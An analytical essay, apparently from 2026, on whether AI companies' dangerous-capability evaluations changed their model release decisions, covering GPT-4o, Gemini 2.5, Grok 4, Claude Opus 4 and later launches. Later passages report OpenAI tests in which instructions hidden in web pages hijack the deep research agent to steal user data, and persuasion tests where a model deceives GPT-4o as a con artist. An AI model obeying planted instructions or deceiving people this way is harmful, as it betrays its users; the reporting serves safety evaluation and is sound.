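The party is weak evidence because OpenAI could have cancelled it. The compressed schedule matters more, and OpenAI did not deny it. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said it had committed to allowing more time in future. An anonymous member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing was "squeezed". This person said the team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators ready in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that the group would have limited time to analyse them, according to the same person.

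The same team member said that in April the team had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Under this plan, a bad result could have changed which version customers received, but OpenAI would still have launched a model.

The plan counts against the view that the tests were a pure formality, though the only evidence for it is one anonymous account from someone with an interest in defending the process. It was also better suited to a clear result than an ambiguous one. If novices had done somewhat better on a biology task with GPT-4o, for example, reviewers might have needed weeks to decide whether the difference was real, and they did not have that long. Many employees expected the model to pass. OpenAI launched the new version, so on this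 evidence the tests did not change its decision to launch.

Complaints from former employees give some support to the view that the company was rushing. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on long-term AI risks, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left in February, so he did not witness the GPT-4o tests.

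The public could not check any of this at the time. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, about three months after the launch.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

In 2025, critics turned to launches that came without a safety report. The table gives the dates and what each developer said.

| Model | Launch | Report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March | Model card on 16 April, with a fuller report to follow general release | Google had tested the model before release, and a report was forthcoming |
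| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card at launch or planned | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Model card dated 20 August | xAI had carried out internal evaluations |

Google first gave its explanation on 2 April, and a week later Fortune found that no model card had appeared. After Google published one, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted a governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised further reports on dangerous capability evaluations, including one "coming soon". The version updated on 9 May no longer had that promise in its opening paragraph. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explains that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, and kept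 some safety findings for a separate audit.

Many critics said Google had broken a promise. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul summit commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

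These complaints are about what Google owed the public, and could be justified even if the tests shaped the launch. A delay in publishing does not show that decision-makers lacked the results. Executives can read a rough internal summary the day testing ends, while a public document needs editing and legal review, and may have to leave out details that would help an attacker. If Google's account of the Gemini 2.5 Pro cyber alert is right, a test can affect safeguards even at a company that is slow to publish.

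This defence weakens the case that the tests were ignored, but it isn't evidence that anyone acted on them before launch. Late publication may also reduce a test's influence. An executive who expects outsiders to read a bad result on launch day has more reason to act on it than one who can publish it after attention has moved on.

OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a separate system card for GPT-4.1, which a spokesperson said was "not a frontier model," according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI had nonetheless advertised it as better than some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. The following month, when the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

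The spokesperson explained why there was no report, but did not say whether OpenAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Skipping some tests can be reasonable if a stronger model has already passed them. But the developer decides what counts as a frontier model, so it can exempt a launch from reporting without showing outsiders the comparison that would justify it.

Critics and defenders of xAI disagreed about whether the company had tested Grok 4 at all. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported the company's claim that it had carried out internal evaluations. A critic quoted by TechCrunch said that other leading developers at least did something to assess safety before deployment and document the findings, and that "xAI does not". But Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations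 on the model. Both could be partly right, since xAI had published no documentation.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed six weeks after the launch. As the newsletter article *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, xAI said that the model had strong biology and chemistry capabilities, which meant that preventing misuse depended on the safeguards. A version of the article on the forum LessWrong adds that xAI apparently put instructions against misuse into the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before each conversation, only in late August. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also notes that xAI did not say whether it met its own limit, which allowed the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

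The late safeguard is more revealing than the late model card. Either xAI knew about the biology and chemistry results in July and launched without a protection that it added within two months, or the relevant tests came too late to affect the launch. Other filters may have been in place from the start, and the tests may well have prompted the new instructions, but by then the public already had the model. By contrast, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, describes safety tests that xAI carried out before releasing that cheaper model in September. It also describes input filters and a fixed reminder of the safety policy for developers' applications.

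## The published record of conclusions and launches

Missing and late reports make it hard to tell what a company knew on launch day. The conclusions of published reports are easier to check, and nearly all of them allowed the company to release the model. For about three years, it was fair to say that every published conclusion about dangerous capabilities had permitted the launch the company was planning, but this stopped being true in 2026.

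The table lists 12 launches of new models or agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from March 2023 to September 2026. For each, the developer published a conclusion about a specific dangerous ability. The selection leaves out minor updates and favours launches where the conclusion differed from the company's earlier ones. It is far from complete, since systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* lists 27 Claude models up to the end of June 2026. Six of the launches are OpenAI's, four are Anthropic's, and Google and xAI have one each. Meta has none, so the table can't be used to judge its record.

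| Launch | Model | Published conclusion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Earlier versions were ineffective at replicating themselves | General release |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Medium: could help experts plan a known biological threat | General release |
| February 2025 | Deep research (OpenAI) | Without safeguards, close to helping novices make known biological threats | General release |
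| Late March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Set off the early-warning alert for hacking, but below the danger threshold | Public preview, then general release |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Below High in all three fields | General release |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Might need ASL-3 protections; did not need ASL-4 | General release with ASL-3 protections |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | Strong in biology and chemistry; preventing misuse depended on safeguards | General release, six weeks before the report |
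| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Treated as High for biology as a precaution | General release with stronger safeguards |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Below the threshold for automating AI research, though this was hard to establish | General release |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Too powerful for public release | Restricted access |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Could cause serious damage without safeguards | General release of Fable 5 with safeguards; restricted access to Mythos 5 |
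| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical for hacking; safeguards sufficient | General release after a delay; advanced hacking functions restricted |

Eleven of the 12 conclusions came with a public release of at least one version of the model. The exception is Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only after a delay.

Developers' conclusions about their models became more worrying, but they continued to launch them. METR quotes OpenAI's findings that o1-preview could help experts plan known biological threats, and that models like deep research were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In April 2025, OpenAI still placed o3 and o4-mini below its High threshold in every field. Three months later, OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took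 precautions anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers that could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities in their 2025 models.

The companies' reasons for launching changed as a result. Until early 2025, they could usually argue that a model was too weak to be very dangerous. Since then, for biology and hacking, they have relied more on arguing that their safeguards are good enough. Anthropic said that Fable 5's hacking abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards, so it launched the model with a system that passes some queries to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical and then lists the protections the company added.

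Anthropic kept the same arrangement for its next models. It said Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. According to dsebastien's notes, the 5.2 versions followed on 9 November 2026, and verified organisations could again use the Mythos version.

### Where the unbroken run ends

If "launch" means general release of a whole model, the claim holds on this record until 7 April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that on that day Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too powerful for the public and restricted it to roughly 50 vetted cybersecurity partners. But Anthropic may never have planned a general release of this model, in which case the conclusion did permit the planned launch.

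OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence that evaluations affected a release decision. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. It released the model on 3 September.

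In 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, because of a US government order. That autumn, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it attributed to alignment results. Neither case, nor any of those above, shows a dangerous capability evaluation leading a company to cancel outright a release it had already announced.

### How much a run of approvals can prove

Suppose that some fraction *p* of frontier models deserve to be stopped, that the tests catch every one of them, and that the company always acts on the result. If the launches are independent of one another, then:

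*chance of no stops in n launches = (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 5% of models deserved stopping, a careful company that stopped every one of them would still have about a 36% chance of launching 20 models in a row (0.95²⁰). If 15% deserved stopping, the chance would fall to about 4%, and such a record would start to look suspicious.

A company that approved everything would be certain to have an unbroken run of approvals, so such a run is always some evidence against the company. The strength of that evidence depends on *p*. An observer who began by considering a careful company and one that approves everything equally likely would end up about 74% confident that the company approves everything if *p* were 5%, and about 96% confident if it were 15%. Nobody knows the true figure. It was probably close to zero for the models of 2023, so their launches lengthen the run but reveal little about how a company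 would treat a dangerous model.

The calculation also assumes perfect tests. If 15% of models should be stopped but the tests caught only a third of them, the company would have reason to stop about 5% of its models, and the chance of 20 straight approvals would return to 36%. An unbroken run of approvals is therefore as consistent with rare danger as with more common danger that the tests usually miss.

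Independence is the weakest assumption. OpenAI assessed o3 and o4-mini in the same system card, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Even separate models from one company go through many of the same tests and the same reviewers, so a blind spot at one launch will probably recur at the next. Twenty launches may contain only as much information as ten or five independent ones:

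| Share of models that deserve stopping | 20 independent launches | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 60% | 77% |
| 15% | 4% | 20% | 44% |

With five independent launches, even a 15% rate would leave a 44% chance of no stops.

The record of system cards is also subject to selection bias. A company that abandons a model in private will probably not publish a system card for it, so a list of system cards could show an unbroken run of launches no matter how many models the company had stopped.

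### Rules that changed as the thresholds came near

A model can also comply with a company's safety framework because the company has changed the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised theirs shortly before launches that the old wording might have complicated.

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, and o3 and o4-mini were the first models it launched under that version. A clause on marginal risk lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in a field if a rival releases a High or Critical model in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. OpenAI reasoned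 that a rival's reckless release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that, since it concerns the level of safeguards and does not permit a launch merely because a competitor has launched first. But if missing safeguards were the only obstacle to a release, lowering the requirement would permit it. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune the clause showed that competitive pressure was governing the company's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

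The new version also dropped mass persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks before release. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, noting that the 2023 framework had a Critical level for content able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Fortune, defended the change because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework lists sensible kinds of protection against misuse but leaves it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Since a High model's release now depends on that judgement, the vagueness gives OpenAI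 considerable room to approve a launch.

There is little evidence that the revision allowed a particular launch that the old rules would have blocked. OpenAI defended the release of GPT-6 Astra by citing its own safeguards and did not cite a rival's behaviour. The old ban on releasing anything above Medium might not have blocked ChatGPT agent, because it applied to the score after safeguards, and OpenAI could have argued that the safeguards brought the agent down to Medium.

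OpenAI also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's policy has changed more often. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed attempts to draw out a model's abilities. It also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to provide the sixfold safety margin in the original policy. Both lapses were small, and the extra time may well have improved the tests, but Anthropic responded to each lapse by relaxing the rule.

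On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop an employee recruited by a foreign government from stealing the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change affected the launch only if the company's defences did not yet meet the old standard, in which case the old wording could have delayed the release. The published version history does not show whether they met it.

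Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised a separate objection on the day of the launch. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3, but it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without those detailed tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. It also rejected the suggestion that it could change the rules at any time, since the board must approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete acknowledged that Anthropic had recorded the change in a document linked from its website, but argued that a company should flag such a change more clearly.

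### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it difficult to judge whether its models had crossed a different threshold, the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Its policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed this threshold, meaning an argument that identified the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, five days after launching Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that the model had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. As an additional precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

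Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which was previously the test for the next level up. Anthropic also stopped promising an affirmative case, though it recommended that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" for safety at the new threshold.

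The most controversial change was to the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it moved stronger security against theft by states into its industry recommendations.

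Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy also cites inconclusive tests. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company added that a single developer might be unable to provide the protections at the higher levels.

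Williams and Freund describe another of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger enormous costs or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. If that is right, the promise that was supposed to give the tests authority also put pressure on the people interpreting them. This is a good reason to doubt borderline conclusions from before 2026, but a less persuasive reason to drop the promise, because an outside body could have taken over the judgement instead.

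There is also dispute over how binding the promise had been. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund confirm that since its second version the policy had let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Both accounts can be true, since the exception was in a footnote and many readers took the commitment to be firm.

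Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably, partly because it requires Anthropic to publish a report on its overall risk every three to six months. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, while the reaction would be much weaker if Anthropic admitted to high risk in a report and defended the launch. They were less worried than some other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

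On 2 April 2026, Anthropic amended the policy to clarify that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Five days later, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although it no longer had a rule committing it to pause.

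## Features withheld and access limited before 2026

In the cases before 2026, a developer usually released a product but withheld one feature or one way of accessing it, citing risk, whereas Mythos Preview was a whole model kept from the public. If test results drove those earlier decisions, dangerous capability evaluations were already affecting release decisions by then.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine reads text aloud in an imitation of a person's voice, using a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on 29 March, announced that the company would preview the model but not release it widely. OpenAI cited the potential for misuse, a concern it called "especially top of mind in an election year". A few partners had been trying the model since late 2023, including an education company and a health system that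 used it to restore a young patient's lost voice.

OpenAI was already selling speech made with the same model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), Voice Engine had powered ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers since November. The developer service offered six preset voices, which OpenAI made from recordings of professional actors. The company withheld the option for customers to create a new voice by supplying a recording.

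OpenAI said it had tested an early version internally on public and private voice samples, and that this work informed its safeguards. It published no results, so readers could not learn, for example, how often a copied voice fooled a listener or passed a bank's voice check. OpenAI's safety framework, then three months old, had no threshold for impersonation.

The model is designed to copy voices, so OpenAI hardly needed a formal evaluation to discover the danger. A commentator at GZERO Media argued that OpenAI did not need a limited trial to understand the risks, because fraudsters had already faked President Biden's voice in robocalls and children's voices in calls asking parents for money. The trial could still have shown whether the safeguards worked. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voice was AI-generated, and OpenAI watermarked the audio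 and monitored its use. But OpenAI did not report how well these measures worked.

The company said any wide release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a list that blocked imitations of prominent people. Both conditions are safeguards, so a capability score could not have determined whether they were met.

In June 2024, OpenAI said it would also limit GPT-4o's speech to preset voices, and its new ChatGPT voice models in 2026 still had only preset voices. However, the public could get voice cloning from ElevenLabs, a start-up that had offered it since early 2023.

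Legal and political pressure could also explain OpenAI's caution. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that US regulators banned AI-generated voices in robocalls in February 2024, the month before the announcement. The ban did not stop OpenAI from selling custom voices, but a scandal over a cloned politician would have been especially damaging that year.

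### Microsoft's speech models

Microsoft had made a similar choice with VALL-E, a research model that its staff described in January 2023 and that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. In June 2024, Microsoft researchers reported that a successor, VALL-E 2, matched human speech on two standard collections of recordings. Microsoft released neither model. It warned that people could use such systems to impersonate a speaker or defeat voice identification, and said it had no plans to put VALL-E 2 into a product.

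Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft published measurements, including how natural the speech sounded and how closely it resembled the speaker. These tests measured quality, and a high score counted as a research success. Microsoft named no score above which it would withhold a model. It had withheld the original VALL-E well before its researchers reported matching human speech, so that result cannot explain its policy of withholding the models. Both models were research projects, so Microsoft did not give up an announced launch.

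### Deep research and the programming interface

Deep research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. On 25 February, it extended access to the $20 Plus plan and published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). OpenAI did not offer the model through its application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests automatically.

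An early version of the system card linked this limit to OpenAI's work on persuasion risk, which would have made it an unusually clear case of a company restricting access because of a dangerous ability. OpenAI reportedly said soon afterwards that the wording was wrong and that its persuasion research was separate from its API plans. The current card's passage on persuasion says OpenAI is reconsidering how to assess the risk, but no longer mentions the API.

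The persuasion explanation was plausible. An API makes it easier to produce messages in bulk. OpenAI had also argued that deep research was poorly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive to run and had low rate limits, and an API could have relaxed those limits.

OpenAI had also run three persuasion tests. In the first, human graders compared the model's arguments with persuasive replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Deep research and the other models scored roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the human replies. In the second, the model played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. In the third, it had to trick GPT-4o into saying a codeword without arousing suspicion.

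OpenAI ran the con-artist and codeword tests on deep research without web browsing, so they did not show whether the agent could research a target and tailor its message. The company acknowledged that real-world persuasion risk also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it at scale and present it over time. It rated deep research Medium for persuasion based on the evidence it had. The framework in force at the time allowed OpenAI to release models rated Medium, so the rating did not require it to keep the model out of the API.

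OpenAI's next release makes the persuasion explanation much less likely. On 27 February, two days after the deep research card, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) announced that developers on every paid tier could use GPT-4.5 through the API. The table compares the two models using results from the deep research card and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*.

| | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
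| Persuasion rating | Medium | Medium |
| Con-artist conversations that ended in a payment | 36% | 57% |
| Share of the available money obtained | 21% | Less than 21% |
| Success in the codeword test | 24% | 72% |
| Available through the API | June 2025 | 27 February 2025 |

GPT-4.5 often asked for only two or three dollars, so it got paid more often than deep research but raised less in total. On the codeword test, it was three times as successful as deep research. If persuasion scores had determined API access, OpenAI would have had at least as much reason to withhold GPT-4.5 as deep research.

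Cost is a more ordinary explanation for keeping deep research out of the API. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) called the feature "very compute intensive" and promised higher limits once the company had a cheaper version. In *Does OpenAI API support the Deep Research model?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user guessed that the company was keeping an expensive feature in ChatGPT to sell bigger subscriptions. But high cost did not keep GPT-4.5 out of the API, even though OpenAI described that model as very large and compute-intensive too.

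The same contributor pointed out that deep research could search the web more extensively than the API's search tool allowed, which suggests the API may not have been ready. OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* later announced API access to deep research, web search for OpenAI's reasoning models, and webhooks, which alert a customer's software when a job finishes. These alerts are useful for an agent that may take half an hour to answer. The joint launch is consistent with an engineering delay but doesn't prove there was one.

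The limit lasted nearly five months from the agent's launch. OpenAI's *o4-mini-deep-research* lists a version of the smaller API model dated 26 June 2025. By then competitors had similar tools. Google had released its own product called deep research in December 2024, although Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* found Google's reports shorter and shallower than OpenAI's. Users in *Deep Research API Timeline*, another forum thread, noted that volunteers had already built an open-source imitation.

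### What the corrected wording reveals about stated reasons

OpenAI put deep research in the API about ten weeks after it dropped persuasion from its safety framework. That timing fits either a review of persuasion risk or an engineering delay, though someone who had read only the original card might have concluded that OpenAI withheld the model until it finished the review.

A company can give a wrong reason for a decision without trying to deceive anyone. The staff who write a system card may not be the people who decide when a product reaches developers. They could easily see that the company is rethinking persuasion and that the model is not in the API, and wrongly conclude that the first caused the second. A correction can also be mistaken or self-serving. In this case, the release of GPT-4.5 supports the correction, and that evidence, unlike either version of the card, does not depend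 on OpenAI's description of its own motives.

The same document gives somewhat better evidence that test results affected safeguards. OpenAI's *Deep research*, the web version of the card, says that the company strengthened its protections because its reasoning models had become more capable and because of the Medium ratings. OpenAI taught these models to refuse political persuasion tasks, and added monitoring and targeted investigations of suspected influence operations. These measures address the persuasion risk much more directly than the API limit did. However, the link to the ratings is again OpenAI's own explanation, and the company describes the refusals as part of its work on a series of models, so a persuasion score for deep research may not have prompted them.

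### Measured abilities and general judgement

OpenAI and Microsoft published nothing to suggest that a different measurement would have changed the voice restrictions. Both companies could have reached the same decision by listening to a few samples and reading about telephone fraud. Their decisions may well have been right, but that is not evidence that an evaluation influenced them.

Measurement and judgement can be hard to separate even when a company publishes detailed results. For the deep research system card, OpenAI tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages could hijack the agent. In the text-only tests, these attacks succeeded in about 1.5% to 4% of attempts before OpenAI added safeguards, depending on the attack, and in no more than about 0.5% afterwards. OpenAI also stopped the agent from constructing its own web addresses, because an attacker could have used one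 to steal a user's private data.

The scores are good evidence that the safeguards worked together. But OpenAI justified the ban on constructing addresses by explaining how such an attack would work, which it could have done without any score. Also, the tests measured how easily attackers could make the agent act against its user, not whether the agent could help someone cause severe harm.

### Why a small restriction reveals less than a delayed flagship

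In a simplified model, a company withholds a product or feature when:

*chance of a serious misuse scandal × loss from the scandal > profit given up*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a scandal would cost a company $200 million. If a custom-voice feature would earn $2 million, the company should withhold it if the chance of a scandal is above 1%. If delaying a flagship model would cost $100 million, the company should accept the delay only if the chance of a scandal is above 50%.

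Suppose that, before any testing, the company puts the chance at 5% for each product. It will withhold the voice feature and launch the flagship. If tests then raise both estimates to 60%, it will delay the flagship and still withhold the voice feature, so the tests will have changed only the expensive decision.

When a company loses little by withholding a feature, a reassuring test result is the most likely to change its decision. If a trial lowered the estimated risk of the voice feature from 5% to 0.5%, the company would release it. OpenAI seems to have reasoned similarly about Voice Engine, since it said the small-scale tests would help it decide whether and how to offer custom voices widely.

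OpenAI's restrictions probably cost it little money. It could still sell preset voices, which were enough for uses such as reading blog posts aloud. Much of the harm from withholding custom voices fell on other people, including patients who might have recovered something like their own voice. Keeping deep research out of the API also left subscription sales intact, and Willison (2025) noted that Pro subscribers got 120 uses a month while Plus subscribers got 10. If the forum user's guess about subscriptions was right, the API limit may have made OpenAI money, which would have given the company a reason to impose it even without a safety concern.

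OpenAI's later limits on GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking functions are stronger evidence, because they followed a specific finding about hacking and OpenAI also delayed the model.

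## The biological risk designations of 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model that the company thought might be near or past its danger threshold for biological weapons. The companies could no longer show that ordinary protections were enough, although none had shown that its model was dangerous. These cases test whether evaluations influence release decisions better than the withheld features do, because each company had published its threshold before it had the results.

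### Claude Opus 4's test results

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, like all its earlier models, but released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models separates rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is presumably too weak to cross the threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and a model that does well on one has probably crossed it. Most of the tests were rule-out tests.

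The most direct evidence came from a trial with novices. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
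| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. A ratio of 5 or more, or a gap of 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical mistakes, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

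The arithmetic supports that caution. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, and with so few participants a three-point difference could easily be chance. The upper limits were less useful. The trial could raise doubts about a model, but it could not have shown significant additional risk by Anthropic's own definition, because with a control average of 25%, even perfect scores in the Opus 4 group would have produced a ratio of only 4 and a gap of 75 points.

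The other biology tests also gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
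| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Near human level on three |

Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one virology task, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4's scores on both tasks fell in the middle range, which required further evaluation, and Anthropic still decided that it did not need ASL-3. The image questions no longer distinguished between the models, since even the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts. Anthropic also considered its weapons questions unreliable because the scores depended heavily on human graders.

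Expert opinion seems to have mattered as much as any test score. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, although it still made critical errors. They found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. One internal team summarised the evidence, a second criticised the summary, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

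Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 precautionary and provisional. But according to its announcement, the policy also required the higher standard when the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. An inconclusive result for Opus 4 was therefore enough to require ASL-3.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

The main new protection was Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they are produced and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company was mainly worried about people getting long, repeated guidance, so the classifiers were not meant to stop someone learning a single widely available fact. Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations, paid outsiders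 to report ways around the classifiers, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Employees needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights. Another control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would give the company more time to notice a theft.

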